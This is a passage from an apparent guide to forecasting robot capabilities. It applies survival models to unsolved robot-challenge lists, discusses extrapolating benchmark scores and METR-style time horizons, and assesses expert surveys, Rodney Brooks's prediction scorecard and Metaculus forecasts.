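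$$\left(\frac{4.2}{4.2+10.6}\right)^3\approx 0.02$$

or about one in 43. The same calculation with twelve independent tasks gives about one in 18 million. One in 43 is still decent evidence that the second list is harder or less attractive to enter, but it leaves room for luck.

Counting entrants also weakens the bound on the second list. Three divided by 10.6 months is 0.28 per month, so the record is compatible with a successful entrant arriving about every three and a half months. If the first one brings ten solutions, as Physical Intelligence did, most of the second list could be solved at once.

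Dependence matters even more for a question about the whole list. Suppose each of the fifteen tasks has a 21% chance of being solved by some date. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is solved is 97%. If they all depend on whether one company enters, it could be as low as 21%. The expected number of solutions is about three in both cases, so a forecaster who gives only that number hides the difference.

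### Open tasks that nobody has tried

Exposure measures time on the calendar, and robots don't solve tasks by waiting. It would be much better to divide by the number of serious attempts, but companies rarely announce the ones that fail. A simple way to think about it is

$$\text{solution rate}=\text{serious attempts per month}\times\text{chance that an attempt succeeds}$$

A rate of 0.02 a month could mean that someone tries a task about every two years and usually gets a bit less than halfway to reliable success, with an even chance of one good run, or that five laboratories try every month and almost always fail. A $100,000 prize might get the task solved by spring in the first case, but would probably just produce more failures in the second.

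DARPA reduced this uncertainty by offering large prizes, running its contests on fixed dates and watching every team. When every vehicle failed in 2004, it was clear that teams had tried. Holson offers a medal and a write-up. These were enough to attract Physical Intelligence, which described its entry as a side project, but they are a weak incentive for a company that would have to build a new gripper to enter.

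The best available evidence on whether people are attempting a challenge comes from robots doing similar tasks elsewhere. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids tidy a bedroom in under two minutes and make the bed together, with each robot using its own cameras to judge what the other is about to do. The video dates from around 11 May 2026, when the newsletter The Rundown covered it in *Figure's robots make a bed together* (Mossalgue, 2026). Figure describes the robots spreading and smoothing a comforter but doesn't mention sheets, which Holson requires. The video and the hotel event in Beijing are good evidence that people are working on robotic bed-making. There seems to be no similar evidence for winding and throwing a yo-yo, so that challenge could easily be unsolved because of a lack of interest.

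### Which tasks get posed, and which get remembered

People who set challenges try to pick tasks slightly beyond what robots can do, because a task that is too easy is boring and one that is too hard attracts nobody. Holson did the same, so his median of three months applies only to tasks that an experienced roboticist thought were nearly within reach. A randomly chosen household chore might already be solved or might be decades away.

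The bias changed between the two lists. Holson wrote the second just after watching a robot do most of the first, and he chose tasks that the winning methods looked unsuited to. If a setter does this well, the time to solution will stay roughly the same even if robots are improving quickly, because the tasks get harder at the same pace. A longer wait on the second list could mean that progress has slowed or, equally, that Holson got better at setting tasks.

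We can address this by comparing the actual time with the setter's own forecast. Robots finished nearly all of the first list about 15 months before Holson expected. This is stronger evidence of fast progress than the three-month median because it accounts for his choice of tasks. We can't make this comparison for the second list because he gave no dates. New challenges would be much more useful to forecasters if their setters gave an expected date for every task.

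The date a challenge was posted is also a less meaningful starting point than it looks, because work on the task may have begun years earlier. In DARPA's ARM programme, which ran around 2012, robots were already trying to unlock doors with keys. In 2018 Boston Dynamics published a video of a four-legged robot with an arm pulling a door open and walking through it while a man got in the way. Unlocking a door with a key took three and a half months counting from Holson's post, but about 13 years counting from the ARM programme. The first figure is the right one for estimating how soon a newly posed task near the edge of what robots can do will be solved, and the second for estimating how long a manual skill takes to develop from scratch.

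Forgotten challenges bias the record in the same direction. People still write about the Grand Challenge because somebody won it. A challenge from the same year that nobody won, and that its sponsor dropped, is hard to find twenty years later. Suppose ten challenges were solved after two years each, and another ten were abandoned unsolved after ten years each. The full record has ten solutions in 120 challenge-years, which gives an estimated median of about eight years. A historian who finds only the ten solved challenges would estimate a median of 1.4 years. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true share of forgotten challenges in robotics, but the error could be severalfold.

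The remedy is to collect challenges before knowing how they turn out. A forecaster could save every list of unsolved robot tasks published in 2026, including the ones that get no attention, and check them all at the end of each year. Holson's lists are valuable partly because he continues to show which tasks are unclaimed.

### When the rate itself changes

The constant-rate model also ignores the clear improvement in robots over time. The best score on RoboDojo more than doubled between September and November 2026, although some of that gain came from a change in the type of system. If robots keep improving, a task that is impossible in January could be easy by December, so early months without a solution are weaker evidence about the months that follow.

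A common way to allow for this is the Weibull model, in which the probability that a task is still open after $t$ months is

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\theta)^k}$$

Here $\theta$ sets the timescale and $k$ sets how the rate changes. With $k=1$ the rate is constant, as before. With $k=2$ it grows in proportion to the time since the challenge was posed, so it is twice as high at twelve months as at six. With $k$ below 1 the rate falls.

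For the second list, the chance that all fifteen tasks would remain unsolved after 10.6 months is 5% when $15\,(10.6/\theta)^k=3$. With $k=1$, this gives $\theta\approx 53$ months and the same median as before, about three years. With $k=2$, it gives $\theta\approx 24$ months and a median of about 20 months, or September 2027. The lack of solutions therefore rules out a median below about three years if $k=1$, but only below about 20 months if $k=2$.

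We can't tell from Holson's lists which value of $k$ is right. The rate of solutions on the first list seems to fall, since twelve came in four months and then none, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern even if the rate for each task were rising. Telling the two effects apart would take many more challenges, with solutions spread over several entrants. Until then, it makes sense to calculate the forecast both ways and treat the gap as part of the uncertainty.

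### A probability for making a bed

Suppose the question is whether Holson will accept a robot's solution to the make-a-bed task by 31 December 2027, a little under 13 months after 5 December 2026. The robot has to put on top and bottom sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows. It can take up to ten times as long as Holson, and it only has to match his standard of neatness, which his wife considers low.

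With a constant rate, the probability of a solution within $t$ months is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. The answer depends almost entirely on which part of the record the forecaster uses:

| Rate taken from | Rate per month | Probability by 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| First list, to mid-January 2026 | 0.23 | 95% |
| Both lists together, to December 2026 | 0.049 | 47% |
| First list without Physical Intelligence, to mid-January 2026 | 0.033 | 35% |
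| Upper bound from the second list | 0.019 | 21% |

With a rate that rises over time, the upper bound from the second list would be 54% instead of 21%.

The top row is too optimistic because it is based on one company's burst of solutions to tasks that Holson chose before he knew what that company could do. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for this task because it gives making a bed the same chance as using a yo-yo, even though two Figure robots have already done a good part of the bed task. The pooled figure of 47% is a reasonable starting point, but its only justification is that it lies between two misleading records.

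A second approach is to estimate the probability of each step needed for a solution. First, somebody has to make a serious attempt and submit it. Figure and the hotel-event teams have robots that could try, but none is known to have entered, and nobody else entered in almost eleven months. About 70% seems fair for this step, though anything from 50% to 90% is defensible. If somebody does try, the robot has to succeed at least once. Sheets are harder than a comforter because they are thinner and have to go on in the right order, but one good video is enough, which suggests about 80%, with a range of 55% to 90%. Finally, Holson has to agree that the video meets his rules, which is perhaps 90% likely.

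Multiplying the central guesses gives

$$0.70\times 0.80\times 0.90\approx 0.50$$

A fair forecast is 50%, with a range from about 25% under the pessimistic guesses to about 77% under the optimistic ones, which raise acceptance to 95%. The range comes from judgments about attempts and difficulty, so it doesn't have the guaranteed coverage of a statistical interval. The close match with the pooled rate is partly luck.

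The wording of the question matters about as much as the statistics. If any public, uncut video that met the rules would count, even if its makers never entered it, an attempt would be about 90% likely and the forecast would rise to about 70%. For the yo-yo, there is no sign that anyone is trying, so a figure near the bottom row of the table is more sensible.

The forecast should also fall as time passes without a solution. If the 50% is spread evenly over the period, about 27 points of it belong to the months before the end of June 2027. If Holson has accepted nothing by then, the remaining probability is

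$$\frac{0.50-0.27}{1-0.27}\approx 0.32$$

or about one in three. A video of a robot fitting both sheets, even a sped-up one with cuts, would be a good reason to go well above that.

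## How to extrapolate robot benchmark scores

A challenge is either solved or open, so a list of challenges can go months without changing while robots improve. Benchmark scores change with almost every new model, so a forecaster can estimate a rate of progress and project it forward in a few minutes, though the projection can be badly wrong.

### Fitting a trend to record scores

The forecaster first chooses a measure, such as the average score on a fixed set of tasks, and plots each system's score against its release date. The usual practice is to keep only the record-setters, meaning the systems that beat everything released before them, because the question is what the best robots can do. The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of their scores:

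$$\log_2 s = a + b\,t$$

Here $s$ is the score and $t$ is the release date in days. The fitted $a$ and $b$ minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the points. The score doubles each time $\log_2 s$ rises by one, so the doubling time is $1/b$ days.

The best-known robot example comes from Robocurve, a public benefit corporation that measures how well AI and robots do real-world tasks, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine general-purpose language models on a real two-armed robot. The models used direct control, meaning they chose the movements themselves. At each step, the model received three camera views and the state of the arms, then specified a target position, angle and grip for each arm. A trial ended when the model stopped, used up its 40 actions or caused a hardware fault.

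Some models ran at several levels of reasoning effort or service speed, for a total of fifteen configurations. Each configuration attempted six RoboDojo tasks 20 times each: stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. The researchers gave partial credit; in the safe task, for example, each of the three objects placed inside earned 25%, and closing the lid earned the last 25%.

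The record average score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, reaching 48.4% with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The highest rate of completed subtasks rose from 12.4 to 54.4 an hour in 57 days, and the lowest cost per subtask fell from $2.36 to $0.38 in 55 days.

Three different models hold these records, though. Argon had the top score but completed only 7.1 subtasks an hour. The fastest configuration, GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's ultrafast service, cost $4.51 per subtask, and the cheapest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, took more than four minutes per subtask. A forecaster who extends all three trends at once is predicting a robot that combines the best score, speed and cost, which no tested model does.

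### How much depends on single models

Leet and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the doubling time with a bootstrap. For each task and configuration, they drew 20 trials at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and then refitted the line. They did this 20,000 times, and 95% of the doubling times fell between 36.1 and 59.5 days.

The headline doubling time of 53.9 days is near the slow end of that range because it counts Argon as a record-setter. Argon beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by only 0.13 points. The doubling time was around 53 days in the 45% of redrawn data sets where Argon still set a record, and around 42 days in the rest. Leaving out one record-setter at a time gave doubling times from 44.3 to 61.1 days, so "six to nine weeks" is a fairer summary than 53.9 days.

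Even that range covers only chance variation in the trials. The researchers kept the same six tasks in every redraw, so the interval doesn't reflect how much the trend might differ on six other tasks. They also tested the newer models more thoroughly. Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% at high reasoning effort and about 48.3% at extra-high, a gain of about ten points with the same model. Its predecessor, Opus 5, ran only at medium effort. If the older models would also have gained from more effort, the true trend is flatter than the published one.

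The speed and cost trends are even less reliable, because the speed trend rests on only four record-setters and the cost trend on three. For speed, the fitted line gives a doubling time of 45 days, while a line joining the first and last records gives 27 days. Leet and colleagues call the speed and cost fits exploratory.

### Why the exponential has to bend

A score of 48.4% that doubles every 53.9 days would exceed the maximum of 100% after about eight weeks, so the exponential can describe only the early part of the rise.

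A common remedy is to fit a line to the log-odds instead of the log of the score. The odds are the score divided by its distance from 100%, so 50% is odds of 1 and 90% is odds of 9. Odds can double forever without the score reaching 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give some justification for this. They model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

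$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise. In their data on language models, the capability of the best models grew roughly in a straight line over time. If that holds for robots, the log-odds on any one benchmark should also follow a straight line.

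A proper refit would use every record-setter, but two points on Robocurve's fitted line are enough to show the effect. Suppose the score went from 24.2% to 48.4% in 53.9 days. The odds then rose from 0.32 to 0.94, a factor of 2.9, so they doubled about every 35 days:

| Days after the 48.4% record | Log of score | Log-odds | Log-odds, one task stuck at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71% | 63% | 61% |
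| 54 | 97% | 73% | 69% |
| 90 | 154% | 85% | 76% |
| 180 | 490% | 97% | 82% |

The two methods give nearly the same scores for the first month, then diverge quickly. On the log-odds curve, the score reaches 90% after about 113 days, or between 76 and 125 days if the calculation starts from the ends of Robocurve's interval. If it uses points two doublings apart instead of one, the score reaches 90% after about 127 days.

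The last column allows for a ceiling below 100%. The bottle task was close to impossible in Robocurve's set-up, and if one of six tasks stays at zero, the average can't exceed 83%. It is better to set the ceiling from knowledge of the tasks than to estimate it from the scores. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that when only the early part of a curve is available, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

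A later benchmark offers a rough check. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports that Opus 5.5, which was out by 22 September, scored 48.2 out of 100, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 71.0. Over eight weeks from about the same starting score, the exponential predicts 99% and the log-odds curve predicts 74%. The robot and tasks were different, and the log-odds curve's close match is partly luck, but the result counts against the plain exponential.

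### What the score counts

The doubling time also depends on how the researchers awarded partial credit. Suppose the old model gets one object into the safe and a new model gets two. The score doubles from 25% to 50%, but it would have tripled if the stages had been worth 10%, 30%, 60% and 100%. The top averages of 45–48% came mostly from partial credit, and complete successes were relatively rare. Even if the average reaches 90%, robots could therefore be finishing fewer than nine tasks in ten.

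The action limit matters even more. Leet and colleagues found that the models seldom got stuck, and usually made steady progress until they finished, ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo. So the score largely measures how far a model gets in 40 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasps, while the best models did so in about a third. A model that wastes half as many moves gets further, and its score can rise steeply even if it has learned no new skill. Leet and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that a robot that takes hundreds of actions is too slow to be useful. That is reasonable, but the number of actions needed to finish would be a better measure to extrapolate, since it can keep falling after the score reaches its maximum.

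Changes in the control software can also look like progress in the models. In a separate Robocurve experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, GPT-6 Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts with the original controls. With software that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all ten. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost fell from $164 to under $13. If a benchmark adopted software like this between two model releases, the resulting gain would appear to come from the newer model.

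An instance of GPT-6 Astra graded the October trials from camera footage, although Astra was also one of the models tested. If the grader inflates every score by 10% of its true value, the doubling time doesn't change. Adding the same number of points to every score does change it, because low scores rise by a larger percentage. For example, if every score were five points too high, correcting the error would shorten a 66-day doubling time to about 54 days. Bias towards one model would be worse, given that 0.13 points decided whether Argon set a record. People could estimate these errors by regrading a random sample of the videos without knowing which model controlled the robot.

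### Four months of data or two years

Four months is a very short record, and a longer one shows a different trend. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks into a rating index, where a 400-point lead over a rival means ten-to-one odds of outscoring it. The leader's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks.

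Over a year, the slow pace multiplies the odds of success by about 5 and the fast pace by more than 1,000. Playground applies both to the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a real-robot benchmark, where the best language model now finishes about one in ten. In a year, the best model would finish about a quarter of them at the slow pace and nine in ten at the fast pace. At the fast pace, the cost per finished task would drop from about $115 to $12 because fewer attempts would fail.

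The fast pace comes from very few releases. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points within eight days. That is a fivefold rise in the odds and, on a logarithmic scale, more than half of the three-month gain. Playground thinks that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots. If so, part of the jump could be a one-time gain from starting that training, and the five-week doubling would not last. Dedicated robot models have stayed on the slower trend.

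The choice of measure also changes the apparent speed. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Over those three months, the odds for that share doubled about every 11 weeks, compared with five weeks on the other measure. Progress sped up on both measures, but a forecaster who needs dependable robots should use the slower figure.

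### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids the 100% ceiling by measuring the difficulty of the tasks instead of the share completed. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same ones. They define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. They find it by fitting

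$$p_{\text{success}}=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the bracket is zero and the success rate is 50%. With METR's typical $\beta$ of about 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

The horizon has no upper limit as long as someone can supply longer tasks. Comparing horizons at different success rates also shows how much harder reliability is. At that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which matches what Kwa and colleagues found in practice. The formula puts the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, though nobody has verified it that far out. By that estimate, a robot that succeeds half the time at chores that take a person ten minutes would be 99% reliable only on chores that take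 a person three seconds.

METR's six-year record is much longer than any in robotics, but its doubling time depends on the starting date. With newer tasks, METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. Extrapolating the longer trend can also underestimate progress. A METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making forecasts for that year, the researcher considered them much too conservative. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

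### Whether horizons work for robots

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. This is largely true in software but doubtful for robots. A person can stack bowls or stand a bottle up in seconds. In Robocurve's results, the five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their trials, but all nine models together got even one bottle upright in only 6 of 180 trials. The bottles were near the limit of the arms' reach, and the grippers couldn't tilt far enough to turn them easily, problems that human completion times don't reflect.

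METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tried the time-horizon method on RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, using the length of the recorded demonstrations as the human time. METR had no results for individual tasks, so it couldn't test whether longer tasks were harder. It could test this in video understanding, where length barely predicted difficulty, and it recommends reporting a plain percentage in such cases.

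METR's most relevant physical result is for Tesla's driver-assistance software. METR took the average distance between driver takeovers from drivers' reports and converted it into driving time. If takeovers are equally likely at any moment, the 50% horizon is the average time between them multiplied by $\ln 2$, or about 42 minutes for a car that averages one takeover an hour. Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in software and reasoning doubled every two to six months. Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the necessary data, so the 20-month figure describes Tesla's product more than self-driving in general.

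The same calculation would suit a robot that sorts packages all day, but it would measure how reliably the robot works rather than how difficult a task it can do. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that reasoning, if a robot folds towels for eight hours, its time horizon is the time it takes to fold one towel, not eight hours.

Counting steps may work better than counting minutes. Fakti's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* describes LADDER, which tests how many actions in a row a model can get right. The best language models succeed in about a third of tests with eight to ten actions. If every action is equally likely to succeed, that is about 89% per action and a 50% horizon of five or six actions. A leading model built for robots could move one object but almost never managed five or more actions.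 Steps differ in difficulty, since threading a needle and pushing a box each count as one, but a step-based horizon can be compared across models and dates if the steps stay the same.

### The data a sound robot trend would need

Understanding Robots writes in *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* that it doesn't know how fast robots are improving and doubts that anyone else does. The mix of tasks can determine which system leads, as on RoboDojo, so a trustworthy trend needs many more than six tasks, ranging from very easy to very hard. METR had to add 66 tasks that take people under a minute because the older models it tested failed all the longer ones. A robot version might range from touching a block to cleaning a kitchen, so that models from 2024 and 2028 would both score between zero and 100%.

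To measure a trend, testers would have to keep the same robot, control software and objects for years, and rerun old models whenever any of these changed. Running each model at comparable effort and with several action limits would help distinguish better skills from more thinking or fewer wasted moves. Testers should publish complete successes and partial credit for every task, along with the speed and cost of the same runs. They should also include dedicated robot models, because a trend based only on language models is weak evidence about a product that uses something else.

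Human times would still be useful if testers recorded one for a person using their hands and another for an expert teleoperating the same robot. If the expert can't stand the bottles up either, the problem is the arm and a better model may not help, but if the expert does it in twenty seconds, the problem is the model. The teleoperation time would probably predict a robot's success better than the time by hand, although no published study seems to have tested this across a wide range of tasks.

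## How to use expert forecasts of robot capability

Extrapolating a trend requires years of comparable scores, which robotics mostly lacks, so forecasters also ask experts. Some experts predicted dates for robot capabilities a decade ago, long enough ago to check their accuracy.

### Laundry, LEGO and a foot race

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has run the same survey of AI researchers three times. In the first round, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 352 authors from two machine learning conferences estimated when AI could do various tasks. Three of the 32 tasks need a robot body, and each of those got about 30 answers. The table gives the dates by which respondents thought success was as likely as not:

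| Task as worded | 2016, pooled curve | 2016, median answer | 2022, median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | Early 2022 | Late 2021 | 2027 |
| "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", with non-specialized hardware | Late 2024 | 2026 | 2027 |
| "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets", on two legs | Early 2028 | 2026 | 2032 |

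The two 2016 columns come from the same survey. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, while the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, used the median of the years people named. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both fitting and averaging involve judgment calls. For LEGO and the race, the two methods give dates more than a year apart.

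In the survey, a task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year of choosing to, so a task can be feasible before anyone has done it.

Of the three, the race is the closest to settled. A robot at the 2026 Beijing games ran 1,500 metres in under two and a half minutes. At about 60% of that speed, a robot could beat the human record for 5 km on the road, which is a little under 13 minutes. City streets are different from a track, and a robot might overheat or run down its battery over the longer distance, but a top lab could very likely solve those problems within a year. The 2016 respondents' forecast was therefore about right, and the 2022 respondents' forecast was probably about six years too late.

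The laundry forecast seems to have erred in the other direction. Sunday's 99.1% success rate suggests that robots can fold about as well as a shop worker, but the task also requires them to fold "as fast". Robots were still several times slower than people when Rivière and Denain reviewed them in February 2026, and no timing published since then is known to match a shop worker's. If the task is still out of reach, the date forecast in 2016 was at least five years too early. Alexander's table shortens the task to folding "as well as the best humans", which raises the standard of folding and drops the speed requirement, so someone relying on it could misjudge the forecast.

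The LEGO task is difficult because the robot must be able to build any set it is given from the instructions. Nobody is known to have demonstrated a robot that can do this, and one that built fifty sets could still fail on the fifty-first. The earlier of the two dates forecast in 2016 has passed, and the later one is about to.

### Why the survey dates slide

In 2016 the median respondent expected laundry folding to be five and a half years away, and in 2022 the median was still five years. Over the same period, the expected date for the race moved six years later, so the predicted wait did not change. Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds right for a hard but possible task, whatever the current year. The poker forecast is good evidence for this, because the 2022 respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had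 beaten top professionals in 2019.

The forecast dates don't always move later, though. The date for LEGO moved by only one year between those rounds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey in which researchers expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest round, which collected 2,778 responses, or about 250 per task. The forecast for the race was about three and a half years earlier than in 2022, which now looks like a good correction, while the forecasts for laundry and LEGO hardly moved. Respondents gave all three tasks at least even odds of being achieved by 2033, but expected wiring a new house to take until about 2040.

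Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts more than a year of news does. In the 2023 survey, some respondents were asked for the year when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a date 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance in fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 for all tasks but 2116 for all occupations, although the two should be nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that people picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. A forecaster who quotes a date for "human-level AI" in an argument about robots should check whether the question mentioned physical work.

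The respondents were mostly machine learning researchers, and roboticists might forecast robot capability better. These papers compare the two groups only on human-level AI in general. In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, roboticists gave a median of 2065 and other AI experts gave 2061. The difference is small, but it is little evidence of whether the groups would agree about specific robot tasks such as laundry.

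### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has built humanoids since 1992. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. Most of them say "no earlier than" a certain year. Brooks reviewed the list again in mid-2026, in a post that appears on his blog alongside *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*:

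| Prediction | No earlier than | His view in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab demo of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | Has not happened |
| The same robot as an expensive product, then an affordable one | 2030, then 2035 | Open, but he doubts even these dates |
| Robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Correct, declared 18 months early |
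| Robot that carries parcels from a van to inside the front door | 2028 | Correct, declared 18 months early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and by 2040, he hopes) | Open |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks adds a stronger prediction, that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" next to human hands beyond 2036. He expects this partly because he thinks developers are collecting the wrong data, though he allows that dexterity may improve markedly before then. Since "pathetic" has no threshold, he and a robot company could both claim in 2036 to have been right.

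His record is good, but "no earlier than 2028" is easy to get right because it is correct whether the robot arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never. The scorecard is decent evidence that he can tell when a promised date is too early, but weak evidence about when the robots will arrive. He doesn't attach probabilities, so a forecaster has to choose one. About a 10% chance that the robot arrives before the stated year seems fair.

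Brooks also judges his own predictions. In 2018 he predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would arrive no earlier than 2032. He conceded that by the start of 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count his prediction as wrong, because Waymo's staff advise the cars remotely when they get stuck. That is a fair reading of "driverless", but a passenger would probably still call the cars driverless. He is less strict about his prediction for taxi services in 50 cities, where he now accepts cars with remote helpers, which makes it easier to prove him wrong.

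### Promises about cars and home humanoids

Executives made much bolder forecasts about self-driving cars. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in a TED talk that his team was committed to making sure his eleven-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, and that private car ownership would nearly end in major US cities by 2025.

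None of this happened on time. In 2022, Ford closed Argo AI, the developer it was backing. Urmson's remark was closer to a goal than a forecast, but Ford and Zimmer gave dates for commercial use and missed them by a wide margin.

Brooks keeps a list of 20 such forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true yet. His list probably makes executives look worse at forecasting than they are, because he collected it to illustrate hype and counts reliance on remote help as failure. Still, a forecaster who had given each of the 18 even a 20% chance would have expected three or four successes.

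Brooks cites a similar promise from the head of a humanoid company that humanoids would be in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected humanoid sales to 2030 to total about 3.5 million units. Even if each went to a different American home, they would reach fewer than 3% of households. Brooks adds that the companies' current plans for home robots all involve a remote operator.

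Not everyone in the industry talks this way. Brooks quotes a *Wall Street Journal* story from December 2025 in which Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of Weave Robotics, says humanoids are "not yet well defined products". A remark like that deserves more weight than a promise of millions of sales, because the speaker could lose investors by making it.

### What forecasting platforms expect

Metaculus collects probabilities from volunteers and publishes a combined forecast. The questions below come from Metaculus, including its page on Tesla's robots, except the last, which comes from a play-money prediction market. The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of each forecast.

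| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| When will there be a reliable, general household robot? | October 2025 | August 2032 (April 2029 to June 2038) |
| When will a machine match a kindergartner at building LEGO? | October 2025 | March 2027 (April 2025 to January 2030) |
| When will US consumers be able to get Tesla's humanoid? | October 2025 | May 2029 (July 2027 to June 2033) |
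| Will Tesla be able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027? | October 2025 | 18% |
| Will a general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video sell for under $20,000 before 2030? | October 2025 | 42–45% |
| The same question | July 2026 | 74% |
| Will there be a reliable, general household robot before 2030? | December 2025 | 49% |

The two household robot forecasts disagree. The Metaculus forecast implies about a 30% chance before 2030, if the probability rises steadily between the ends of its range and its median, compared with 49% on the prediction market. The resolution rules may differ, so they are the first thing to check. If they are similar enough, about 40% would be a reasonable combined estimate.

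These forecasts can also be stale. The LEGO range still began in April 2025 six months after that date had passed, presumably because some people had entered a forecast and never returned to it. A question with 219 forecasters can therefore reflect the current views of fewer people.

The trend in a forecast is also informative, and here its direction depends on the question. The market gave a reliable household robot a 67% chance in January 2025, and its estimate fell by 18 points that year. Metaculus' estimate for the $20,000 robot rose by about 30 points between October 2025 and July 2026. Many robots already cost less than that, so the main uncertainty is whether one can learn from video, which a robot could do without being reliable. Metaculus now also hosts a series of questions from Epoch AI on wide use, including one on how many signs of household adoption from a fixed list will appear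 before 2033. The estimate in July 2026 was 3.71. Following this number over time should be more useful than treating it as a forecast of any one event.

Metaculus has a reasonable record on AI, though it does better on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. In both groups, the site beat a simple formula based on past frequencies, but its lead was about 30% smaller on the AI questions. The AI questions in Grilo's sample may have been harder than usual, so this doesn't prove AI is harder to forecast.

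### Early on wide use, late on first success

Holson was about 15 months too pessimistic about first successes, and the car executives were years too optimistic about wide use. This pattern may not generalize, but Brooks suggests that people make the second error because they expect one process to move as fast as another: hype spreads in months, research takes decades, and adoption takes decades more.

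The rule works for some of the other cases. The 2022 survey predicted too late a date for the race, and Brooks now thinks he was too optimistic in predicting that a city would ban human drivers from part of its streets by 2031.

Laundry folding is an exception to this pattern. The 2016 survey forecasts were for when folding would become feasible, not when shops would use it, and they were still years too early. The wording of the question explains much of the error. One good video wouldn't be enough to show that a robot can fold at a shop worker's speed or build any LEGO set, so these tasks have some of the difficulty of wide use even though they count as first successes. The race also requires speed, but a robot can achieve it by repeating much the same movement thousands of times.

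Expert forecasts can also be too pessimistic. Waymo's public taxi service came earlier than Brooks expected, at least by a passenger's standards, because the company used remote staff for problems the cars couldn't solve. Holson made a similar mistake when he assumed that robots would need many-fingered hands to handle keys and socks. Both had good reasons to think one approach would be slow, but somebody else found a different one.

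Wide use can also come faster than expert observers expect. Brooks admits he didn't foresee how quickly SpaceX would scale up Falcon 9 launches, from 46 in the rocket's first eight years to 582 by the start of 2026. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of them. A robot maker that uses its own machines could grow in a similar way, without having to persuade buyers first.

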